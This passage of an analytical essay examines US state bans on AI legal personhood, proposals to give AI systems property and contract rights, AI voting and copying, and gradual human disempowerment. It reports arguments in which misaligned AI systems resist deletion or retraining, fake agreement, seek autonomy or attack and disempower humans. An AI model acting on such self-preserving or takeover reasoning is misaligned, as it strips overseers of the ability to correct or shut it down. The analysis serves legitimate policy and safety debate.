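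An AI system also could not be an officer, director or manager of any company or partnership. An appointment like SKAI's at Samruk-Kazyna would be void. This ban is broader than Delaware's rule because it also covers LLC managers. But it excludes only AI systems, so an LLC could still appoint a company that an AI system ran as its manager.

The property clause covers land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system earns would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If a developer writes an agent, a firm offers it to customers, and one customer uses it to earn $20,000, all three could claim the money, and the bill does not rank their claims.

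The owner or user who directed or employed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused, while developers and manufacturers would be liable only for negligence or defects. Calling a system "aligned" would not excuse anyone. Claggett summarised the aim as "the human is responsible before the court". His text does not guarantee this, because it allows the owner to be a company. If that company had too little money to pay, a victim could recover money from its parent company only by proving something more, such as that the parent had deliberately underfunded it. If two companies owned each other, there might be no human to hold liable.

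TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI companies, opposed the bill, partly because it defines AI broadly. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who otherwise praised much of the bill, noted that the definition would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because under it a company could no longer blame its "AI agent" for losses. Claggett promised amendments.

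The House technology committee held three hearings on the bill in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. The bill has not moved since, although Claggett chairs that committee. In November 2026 he said that none of the eight AI bills before it, including the ban on AI marriage, was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. If legislators don't pass the bill by mid-December, someone will have to reintroduce it next year.

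Kentucky may consider a simpler law when its legislature meets in January 2027. Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, plans a bill confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Votes in Idaho and Utah split largely along party lines, so her involvement suggests that the issue is becoming less partisan.

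### What the laws do not control

None of these laws is needed to keep AI systems from voting. State constitutions and election laws already gave the vote to adult citizens before Idaho passed its ban. Tennessee's sponsors cited VIC, but officials had kept it off the ballot in Cheyenne under ordinary election rules, even though Wyoming had no personhood law. During the Utah debate, a senator asked how anyone could give a cow the right to vote. Legal personhood would not give a cow that right, since children and companies are legal persons and cannot vote in state elections.

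The laws do not stop companies from voting either. If a town in Utah copied Fenwick Island's charter, a company run by an AI system could vote there, because the legal person would be the company, which the ban does not cover. Delaware's proposed amendment would exclude such a company. The personhood laws also hardly limit how rich an AI system can become, since they do not apply to a company it runs. AI Frontiers points out that they do not address whether a non-person can run a company.

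The laws also bind only the states that passed them. Suppose another state let AI systems sue, and one won a $20,000 judgment there against a Utah firm. The US Constitution requires states to respect each other's court judgments. In *Fauntleroy v. Lum* (1908), the Supreme Court made Mississippi enforce a Missouri judgment based on a gambling contract, even though Mississippi banned such contracts. Utah's courts might similarly have to help the AI system collect its money.

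Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so a federal statute that made AI systems legal persons would override all four state laws on the matters it covered. Congress has chartered banks and other corporations since the eighteenth century, and a state cannot deny their legal existence.

Current federal proposals are much less of a threat. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for an end to state-by-state AI regulation, but it did not mention personhood, according to SAN. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft law in Congress would, for three years, override state rules on how developers build AI models but not rules on how people use them. A ban on personhood does not regulate how models are built, so it would probably survive, though Ohio's bill might lose the section that requires developers to prioritise safety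 mechanisms.

### Statutes and constitutional amendments

All four personhood laws are ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal by a simple majority. In Utah, repeal would take 38 of 75 votes in the House, 15 of 29 in the Senate and the governor's signature. Utah's law lists the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood, but a legislature generally cannot bind its successors by statute, so a court would follow a later law that granted it.

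It is less clear whether the legislature can tell Utah's judges whom to recognise as a legal person. In a lawsuit filed in January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that the ban takes away the courts' constitutional role in developing the common law, which is judge-made law. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and that the question was political. A trial judge dismissed the case on similar grounds in May 2025, without deciding whether the ban was constitutional.

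A constitutional amendment would settle both points. In Utah, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of all members in each chamber (50 representatives and 20 senators) and then a majority of voters. The 2024 ban received 58 votes in the House but only 19 in the Senate, where four members did not vote, so it fell one vote short of what an amendment would have needed. Idaho also requires two thirds of each chamber and a referendum. Its ban passed 50 to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate, which would have been enough to send an amendment to the voters.

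| Attempt to make AI systems persons | Against a state statute | Against an amendment to the state constitution |
|---|---|---|
| A later state law | Succeeds | Fails |
| A ruling by a state judge | Fails, unless the statute is itself unconstitutional | Fails |
| A federal law | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The difference would matter most if AI companies, or AI systems with money of their own, lobbied for repeal. Repealing Utah's statute would require the support of 53 legislators and a governor. Removing an amendment would require 70 legislators and a majority of voters, and ten senators could block it. A state that wants human control of elections to last would therefore get much more protection from an amendment like Delaware's than from a statute. But an amendment would make a mistaken rule just as hard to remove, which is a stronger objection to permanently banning every kind of legal right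 for AI than to permanently banning AI from voting.

### Whether a ban makes humans accountable

Supporters of these laws most often say that personhood would let companies blame their software. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains how this could happen. A company's separate legal personality normally shields its owners from liability. If an AI system had the same status, someone it injured might have to sue the system rather than its developer, and the system might own almost nothing. Legislators could require the system to carry insurance, but nobody yet knows how much harm it might cause or how much cover would be enough. Courts could make the developer pay in cases of fraud, but they rarely disregard a company's separate personality.

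This is a good reason not to grant today's AI systems legal personhood, but a weak reason to pass a ban, since no American court has recognised one as a person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that the law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. It is often harder to decide which of them should pay, and the Idaho and Utah laws do not address that. California's approach is more useful to a victim. According to Kalantry, a defendant there cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously. This rule works whatever legal status AI systems have.

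Critics also think personhood could sometimes improve accountability. AI Frontiers gives the example of an advanced agent that commits a crime on its own, when no human has been negligent. If the agent were a legal person with assets, a court could fine it or cut off its computing power. But the victim would gain nothing from suing an agent without assets. Ohio's bill takes a simpler approach and appears to make the owner or user pay for any harm, even if they weren't careless.

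### The case for drawing the line early

Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, describe the legislators as "drawing a necessary line". Claggett wants AI personhood ruled out before AI becomes part of daily life. There is a good argument for acting early, because it is easier to refuse a right than to withdraw it. AI systems that already owned property could spend it on lobbying, and as legal persons they might also claim constitutional protection against losing it without compensation. AI Frontiers, which opposes the bans, accepts that a powerful AI could use rights to property and contracts to gather wealth and political power at everyone else's expense.

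It replies that such an AI might manage this without any legal status, and that narrower laws would deal with the danger better, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. A ban on account access could restrict an AI system more than Utah's law does if it covered accounts that the system operated for a company. But such a ban would also stop many people from using software to manage their money, so it would be much harder to pass than a declaration that AI is not a person.

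### Sentience by decree and the lack of a review

Critics object most strongly to legislators deciding a scientific question. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that humans are made in the image of God. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay, contrasts this with legal definitions of death and intoxication, which rest on broad scientific agreement. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

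The objection applies to the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, which declare AI systems non-sentient, but not to the laws in Idaho and Utah, which do not mention sentience. Supporters of the bills can fairly answer that legal personhood has never depended on sentience, since companies are legal persons and are not sentient. A state could therefore deny AI personhood without taking a view on consciousness, which makes Ohio's declaration unnecessary. The declaration's main effect might be to obstruct a later law against mistreating AI systems, because legislators would first have to amend a statute that calls AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes".

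Rost also complains that these laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no procedure for considering new evidence. This is too strong, since any of the four legislatures could repeal its law. His better point is that institutions may stop asking about something the law seems to have settled. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. Rost acknowledges that the parallel is loose, because the AI laws do not restrict research money.

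Rost proposes that a ban should expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. Opponents of Utah's ban now need majorities in both chambers to repeal it, but if it were about to expire, 15 of the 29 senators could end it by refusing to renew it. By then, AI companies might have far more money to spend on persuading them. Rost's other proposal would require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. This avoids the risk because the ban could stay in force until a majority voted to change it.

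## The proposal to give AI systems property and contracts but no vote

Utah law bars its courts from recognising an AI system as a legal person. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose nearly the opposite for the most capable future systems, which could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They think this would make humans safer, because an AI system that can trade with humans has less reason to fight them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights.

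The proposal is less definite about the vote than about property and contracts. But a country that adopted it without changing its election laws would have rich AI systems and an all-human electorate, so the proposal is a good test of how much human-only voting can protect against AI influence.

### Why both sides attack in the game without rights

The argument concerns moderately powerful AI systems whose goals differ somewhat from those of humans. They might escape human control but could not be sure of winning a conflict. Under present law, such a system belongs to the company that built it. The company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals are closer to its own, since a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system also has good reason to resist, because it cannot pursue its goals once the company deletes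 or retrains it. If it resisted, the police and the courts would side with the company.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. An AI attack means permanently disempowering humans. The table gives the AIs' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
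|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring the humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is the same for any payoffs in the same order.

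Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be deleted would help only under narrow conditions. Suppose humans still make the AIs work for them but have to treat them better, which transfers an amount T from humans to AIs. The AIs obey only if T is more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000 of their 5,000, so T must be less than 2,000. Salib and Goldstein set T at 1,500. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no value of T would work, because it would have to be above 1,000 and below 999. Humans might also withdraw the right later, since respecting it leaves them with less.

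*Against Coercion* (2026) asks for a much broader right, one against any interference with an AI system without its consent. It argues that systems forced to serve human values, without being allowed to apply those values to themselves, will fake agreement and plan a takeover. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a right against interference alone would make this danger worse, because humans would have to ignore the AIs and the AIs would do best by attacking humans. *Against Coercion* also calls for legal personhood, which could provide a reason for peace if it allowed AI systems to trade.

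### How contracts change the payoffs

Suppose an AI system could invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, the side that benefits first can refuse to deliver what it promised, so neither side starts. In the model, each side gains 3 from the trade if a court will make a defaulter pay. The system also needs property rights, or its owner could take the computing time away. It needs the right to sue for harm, or people could get better terms by threatening to damage it.

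The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty and rely on a court to enforce it, because the winner of an all-out conflict could destroy the court, the claimant or both. Small trades don't have this problem. They can also continue indefinitely, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained

1,667 × 3 = 5,001,

which is more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking a peaceful partner. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then prefer peace.

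Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and each must decide at the start whether to attack. Trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If future trade is worth 10,000, trading is better as long as that chance is below five sixths. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other enough to choose it.

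The result also depends on how patient the players are. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the players are fairly patient. If each side values the next trade 0.1% less than the current one, all future trades together are worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so no number of trades can add up to 5,000. With one trade a day, that discount is about 30% a year, which would make the players very impatient. At 5% a year, endless daily trades would be worth about 21,900.

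A larger difficulty is that the proposal depends on trade having no foreseeable end, so humans must always have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AI systems become better at every task. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. That would lose her $500 in billings, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if energy were the scarce resource, the system would do better to take the energy humans need and let them starve.

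They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but in both cases neither group could copy itself or hope to do without the other's labour.

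### Why the plan relies more on human votes

Salib and Goldstein's plan would let an AI system keep and invest its earnings, which under present law belong to a human or a company. If AI systems began with 1% of all wealth and increased it by 30% a year, while humans increased theirs by 3%, AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 20 years and about 90% after 29. Humans would by then be more than twice as rich as at the start. The plan could therefore bring the peace and rising incomes it aims for and still leave humans with a tenth of the wealth. Voting would then be humans' main lawful way to control what AI systems did with the rest.

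The proposal's framework "makes no strong prediction" about whether AI systems should also have votes. It considers two views. On the first, politics mostly divides up public money, so giving AI systems the vote would transfer wealth from humans without creating any and would be unlikely to promote peace. On the second, political rights also protect other rights, and without them AI systems might worry that human voters would tax away everything they earned.

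Combining AI property with human-only voting creates a serious problem. If humans had all the votes but only a tenth of the wealth, they would have an obvious reason to raise taxes on AI systems. If AI systems expected this, the promise of property rights would not deter them from attacking, and the safety argument for those rights would fail.

Salib and Goldstein answer that foreign companies and immigrants often own property without having the vote, and that few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the country would then lose the benefits of trade. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because foreigners usually own a modest part of a country's wealth and may have a home government to protect them. Their article also describes a less encouraging case from Portugal around 1600, when the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of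 practising Judaism in secret. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade there, but the Inquisition continued.

A constitution could protect AI systems' property against confiscation, as the US Constitution already protects the property of companies and foreigners. But such protection would also limit what human voters can decide. If it prevented them from taxing AI wealth heavily, they would lose one of their most important powers even though only humans could vote.

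### What happened when companies gained rights

American companies have had much the same combination of rights for two centuries. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation's charter was a contract that the state could not alter as it wished. By the end of the 1880s, the Court treated companies as persons whose property the Fourteenth Amendment protects. Companies still cannot vote in state or federal elections, though some Delaware towns let them vote in local ones.

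Companies have gained other ways to influence elections. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court let companies spend on referendum campaigns. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down, by five votes to four, a federal ban on independent spending by companies and unions in candidate elections. A company may not give money directly to a candidate for Congress, but it can spend as much as it likes on its own advertisements for that candidate.

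An American company in which an AI system made every decision could presumably do the same today. Part of the reasoning in *Citizens United* would favour such a company, because the majority held that the public is entitled to hear political speech whoever the speaker is. But the majority also described corporations as associations of citizens, which would hardly fit a company with no human members.

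Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that, under the first line of reasoning, it might be a constitutional problem that corporations cannot vote if speakers' identity doesn't matter and voting is a form of speech. No court has taken this step, so corporations still cannot vote, even though limits on their campaigning have loosened.

The law on foreign nationals is a better model for limiting AI campaign money. Federal law bans most foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two Canadians living in the United States on temporary visas challenged the ban, and a federal court upheld it. The court reasoned that a political community may reserve self-government for its members. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without a full opinion. Congress could argue that AI systems are also outside the political community, though a ban would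 have to cover companies that AI systems own or run as well.

Campaign spending may influence votes less than people fear. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of contact and advertising on how Americans voted was zero. Those campaigns used human canvassers, letters and phone calls against active opponents, so the estimate may not apply to a much more persuasive AI system that could outspend everyone else. The experiments also did not measure the influence companies gain by lobbying and employing former officials.

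Critics of AI rights often treat the history of company rights as a warning. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, regard corporate rights as the closest legal comparison to robot rights and argue that they have weakened workers, consumers and voters. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues similarly and adds that the rich have used corporate personhood to avoid responsibility for wrongdoing. History partly supports this criticism. Private-law rights did not give companies the vote, but they let companies build up wealth, which made their later right to spend on politics much more valuable.

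### The copying problem

If AI systems did get the vote, the number of voters would depend on how many copies their owners ran. Shulman and Bostrom's warning about manufactured majorities can be turned into a price. Suppose 100 million humans vote, the law gives each running AI system one vote, and a suitable machine rents for $2 an hour. Running another 100 million systems simultaneously for the whole of election day would cost

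100,000,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 billion.

An AI system needs only about a minute to vote, so one machine could run 1,440 copies in turn during the day. About 69,400 machines would therefore be enough, at a cost of about $3.3 million, and one more copy would give the owner a majority.

A waiting period would raise the price of a vote. If a system had to run for 18 years before voting, each vote would cost about $315,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. That would deter anyone who wanted copies only for their votes, but it would do little about copies that did paid work, because any copy that earned more than $2 an hour would cover its own rent.

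Giving each system only part of a vote would not work either. *Debatable AI Persons* includes credence-weighted rights among its options for systems that may or may not be persons. In an election, a system with a 10% chance of being a person might get a tenth of a vote. The owner would then need a billion copies instead of 100 million, raising the election-day price from $3.3 million to $33 million.

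A cap on the combined weight of AI votes would do more, because it could keep humans in a permanent majority. If AI votes could never exceed 10% of the total, 100 million human votes would limit AI votes to the equivalent of 11.1 million, however many copies existed. But a bloc of copies that always voted together could still decide many elections. If humans split 55.5 million to 44.5 million, the bloc's 11.1 million votes could make the losing side win by 55.6 million to 55.5 million. Whoever made the most copies would control the bloc, so the cap would not protect AI systems from each other.

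Another remedy is to make copies share a vote. If a system made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so the system would gain nothing by copying. But election officials would have to decide which systems are copies, and an owner could retrain each one slightly and register it as a new mind. Systems that divide and merge at will, which Schwitzgebel calls "fission-fusion monsters" in *Strange Intelligence*, would be even harder to count.

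The law could avoid that decision by never issuing new votes, so that an AI system could vote only if an existing voter gave up a vote to it. But rich AI systems could offer people money for their votes, and a ban on such sales would be hard to enforce if the payments were disguised as gifts or wages.

AI systems could also be represented in a legislature without having a vote. The District of Columbia elects a delegate to the US House of Representatives who can speak and vote in committee but cannot vote on passing bills. A similar delegate for AI systems would make their interests harder to ignore, and copying AI systems would not let them outvote anyone in the legislature. But if AI systems elected the delegate, the copying problem would return in that election.

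### Control by humans or separate bundles of rights

Neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of AI, want to grant AI systems much less than this proposal does. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they call AI personhood "unjustified and disastrous". They consider two routes to it, the natural personhood of humans and the legal personhood of companies.

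On the first route, they argue that personhood like a human's requires consciousness, and that the way current neural networks are built makes them unlikely to be conscious. They add that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, also says it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because a system runs on silicon. This part of the argument doesn't apply to Salib and Goldstein, who propose giving AI systems the rights of a company and don't require consciousness for them.

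The second route leads directly to their plan. Hoel and Aguirre discuss the loss of human control and the danger of machine corporations, and recommend control by natural persons, registration and decisions that people can read. Requiring human control would rule out two companies that own each other and follow a program's instructions, which Argentina's bill might allow. It would also prevent an AI system from keeping its own earnings, so it could not build up the independent wealth that makes the human vote so important.

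The two sides disagree mainly about whether humans could enforce such a requirement. Salib and Goldstein accept that owners can reliably control weak systems, for which rights would serve no safety purpose. Their plan is for systems that might escape control. If the law requires a human to control a system that can evade control, the system has nothing to lose by fighting. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that the first unaligned systems will be too weak to take over the world, and will therefore probably seek some autonomy instead of revolting. On this view, a government could offer them lawful autonomy before they became dangerous. Hoel and Aguirre's position is safer if developers can keep every system under control or decline to build any they cannot control.

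A government could give AI systems legal rights and still be able to shut them down. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that a state can already shut down an AI system with the legal rights of a company, since states can dissolve the companies they create. Even if the law recognised a system as a natural person, they think American law would permit a reversible suspension that saved the system's computational state, though it might not permit permanent deletion. A system that expected to be restarted would have less reason to resist than one that expected to be deleted. But a government that could suspend AI systems whenever it liked could also do so to avoid paying them, so Salib and Goldstein's plan would need courts to review the government's reasons for suspending a system.

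Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons. They propose assigning these separately to AI systems, rather than choosing between full personhood and none. A legislature could let a trading system own an account and require it to pay damages from that account, without letting it marry, inherit or vote. The law already separates these rights for children, who can own property but cannot vote.

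A state that granted legal rights separately, instead of as a bundle, could adopt Salib and Goldstein's plan and keep its elections human-only. It could also withhold the rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, which Salib and Goldstein think would probably make humans less safe. But a law that gave AI systems property rights would have to state that it conferred no political rights, and even then a court could find that they had a constitutional right to spend on campaigns, as the Supreme Court did for companies.

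### Whether those affected should have a say

Many supporters of democracy believe that people should have a say in the laws that govern them. If AI systems had property rights, they would pay taxes, obey court orders and depend on legislation for everything they owned. An AI system that understood its contracts well enough to keep them could probably also understand an election. Property and contract rights would therefore strengthen the case for letting AI systems vote, although they also make the human vote more important.

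Comparisons with companies and immigrants only partly justify giving AI systems property and contracts but no vote. Companies pay taxes without voting, but their human owners can usually vote somewhere. Immigrants can often become citizens, and many can vote in their home country meanwhile. An AI system with interests of its own would have no owners to represent those interests and no other country to vote in. If it were a person in the moral sense, permanently denying it the vote would be hard to distinguish from past exclusions that most people now consider unjust.

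A defender of human-only voting can reply that copying a system would give its developer far more power than other citizens have, which would be unfair to humans even if every copy were a person and voted sincerely. This argument supports limits such as a cap or shared votes more clearly than it supports giving AI systems no say. It would also be weaker for a system that nobody could copy or retrain.

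Uncertainty about whether AI systems are persons makes it risky either to treat them as equals or to exclude them. *Debatable AI Persons* points out that treating systems that probably aren't persons as equals would mean letting a human die to rescue two of them, and giving them a path to citizenship and the vote. If they were numerous, their political influence could be "enormous and unpredictable". Excluding systems that are persons would also be a grave wrong, but humans could correct it later, whereas extending the vote might be irreversible.

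Some people would avoid the dilemma by not building conscious AI systems. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in November 2026 that current systems are not conscious and that developing conscious ones would be reckless. If consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want everyone to stop until they could design it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). He also worries that training a system on documents about its possible inner life could lead it to believe it deserves rights. Anthropic, whose model Claude he had in mind, treats consciousness as an open question. Not building conscious AI would remove the moral objection to excluding AI systems only if developers could tell whether they had succeeded.

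### What surveys have asked

A human-only vote depends partly on public opinion, but surveys have covered AI rights in general more than voting. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) surveyed 1,061 US adults and asked them to assume that some AI could feel pleasure or pain. About a third would grant such AI legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. Support was lower for AI than for any of the other eight groups in the survey, which included companies, animals and people who will live in the far future.

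*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports on surveys of 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported banning sentient AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the figures do not show that support rose. They also do not measure support for AI voting, because someone can favour legal rights that protect AI systems from cruelty without wanting those systems to vote.

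Opinion could change as people spend more time with AI systems and as those systems argue for themselves. Suleyman was surprised by how many people on X thought society should take AI rights seriously, though replies there are poor evidence of what voters think. Hoel expects a substantial push for legal personhood soon from individuals, companies and AI systems.

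## Two electorates that shut out most workers: South Africa before 1994 and Kuwait

Under Salib and Goldstein's plan, humans could end up with every vote and a tenth of the wealth. If AI systems also did most of the work, the economy would hardly need the people who voted. South Africa before 1994 and Kuwait partly resemble this case. White South Africans dominated national politics for most of the twentieth century while Black workers did most of the labour. In Kuwait, only citizens may vote, and foreigners do most of the work. White South Africans eventually shared the vote with everyone they had excluded. Kuwaiti citizens never extended it to migrants, but their ruler closed the parliament they had elected.

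### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes on their wages, staff the ministries, serve in the army and police, and can bring down a government by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems could do this work, and taxes on AI profits paid for it, governments would have much less reason to keep citizens satisfied. Officials might replace clerks and soldiers one at a time because the machines were cheaper or better, and each replacement would slightly reduce the public's leverage without anyone having to seize power. Companies that profit from AI could also spend money to influence policy and public opinion, which would help them grow richer still.

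Suppose a government with revenue of $100 billion cancels an election, and half of all workers refuse to pay tax in response. If wage taxes supply $80 billion of that revenue, the government loses $40 billion and may soon be unable to pay its soldiers. If wage taxes supply only $5 billion, it loses $2.5 billion and can wait for the protest to end.

The nearest existing example is a rentier state, which relies on income from a natural resource, usually oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison to argue that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It overstates the problem by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf governments usually spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens have few ways to remove them from power.

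Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself harms democracy. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil-rich authoritarian governments have been less likely than others to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo found no such effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over a much longer period. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so established institutions may survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

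### Replies to the theory

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that governments could lose their incentive to serve most citizens. But he expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and sees little reason why they would lose it if their AI systems did what they wanted. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

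Ordinary voters have little reason to be reassured by his reply, because a country run by fifty rich humans would comply with every human-only rule on votes and offices, as long as it held elections of some kind.

Davidson also thinks that humans would stay rich, because they would own the capital and could tax AI systems' wages at more than 50%. Defenders of the theory answer that the state enforces both property rights and taxes, so people would depend on it more even as it needed them less. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state payment has no other income if the government takes it away.

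The most important reply in defence of a human-only vote is that voters in a democracy can replace the government, so they don't have to rely on its goodwill. This assumes that those who run the state will keep obeying election results. The theory's defenders compare future voters to the British king, who decides almost nothing although officials still collect taxes in his name. Critics point out that people noticed when kings lost their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded one king and drove out another, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those before them.

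Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is sceptical of the link between taxes and representation. He is also pessimistic about stopping gradual disempowerment, because competing countries and companies would have to agree not to use better machines. Davidson is more hopeful, since slow change would give people time to see the problem and respond, though they could respond through elections only if elections still worked.

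### How South Africa restricted the vote

White people were about 21% of South Africa's population in 1911, about 19% in 1960 and 11% in 1996. In 1970 they made up a little under a fifth of the workforce but received about 70% of personal income. Roughly nine in ten workers in the gold mines, the country's main source of export earnings, were Black.

The Cape Colony let men of any race vote if they met a property or income requirement and, later, passed a literacy test. When the Cape joined three other British colonies to form South Africa in 1910, the new constitution kept these rules in the Cape but allowed only white people to sit in Parliament. Parliament could remove Cape voters because of their race only if two thirds of its members agreed in a joint sitting of both houses.

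In 1936 Parliament reached the required two-thirds majority and moved Black Africans in the Cape to a separate roll, on which they could elect three white representatives. It later abolished those seats. In 1951 the National Party government tried to remove Coloured voters (the state's term for people of mixed ancestry) from the general roll by a simple majority, but the courts struck down the law. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89, filled it with supporters and obtained a two-thirds majority in 1956. It had also added judges to the highest court, which upheld the change.

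The two-thirds rule therefore protected Coloured voters for only five years. It failed because a simple majority could change who sat in the Senate. An amendment reserving the vote for humans would have the same weakness if an ordinary law could change the membership of the body that votes on amendments.

From 1970 the government also tried to make Black South Africans foreigners. It assigned each of them to one of ten rural "homelands", and when it declared four of these independent between 1976 and 1981, millions of people lost their South African citizenship. Many of them lived and worked in cities far from their assigned homeland. In 1978 the minister responsible, Connie Mulder, told Parliament that the policy would eventually leave no Black South African citizens. Black workers would still have been part of the South African economy, but as foreigners with no claim to vote.

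A new constitution in 1983 gave Coloured and Indian South Africans their own chambers of parliament, but the white chamber had more members than the other two combined. Black Africans, who were about three quarters of the population, had no chamber. Most Coloured and Indian voters stayed home for the first elections in 1984.

### How the white monopoly ended

South Africa's economy depended on the people its constitution excluded, increasingly for skilled work. In *Capitalism and Apartheid* (1985), Merle Lipton argued that racial controls on labour became increasingly expensive for manufacturers, who wanted trained workers and more customers. Early in 1973, tens of thousands of Black workers went on strike around Durban, although almost all strikes by Black workers were illegal. In 1979 the government legally recognised Black trade unions, hoping to make them easier to control.

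The gold mines had some protection from this pressure while they could recruit abroad. In the early 1970s most of their Black miners came from other countries. Malawi withdrew its workers in 1974, and Mozambique became a less certain source after independence in 1975. The mining companies then raised wages sharply and hired many more South Africans, who were harder to send away.

Strikes alone did not defeat the government. In 1987 about 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks, and the companies dismissed around 50,000 of them without meeting the union's demands. But strikes coincided with revolt in the townships, the segregated areas outside white cities where Black people lived. Police killed hundreds of people after school students in Soweto marched in 1976, and a wider uprising began in 1984. Residents refused to pay rent and boycotted white-owned shops. The government declared states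 of emergency and detained thousands of people, but this did not restore order for long.

Foreign pressure grew at the same time. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and South Africa suspended repayments on much of its debt. The following year the US Congress imposed trade and investment sanctions over President Reagan's veto.

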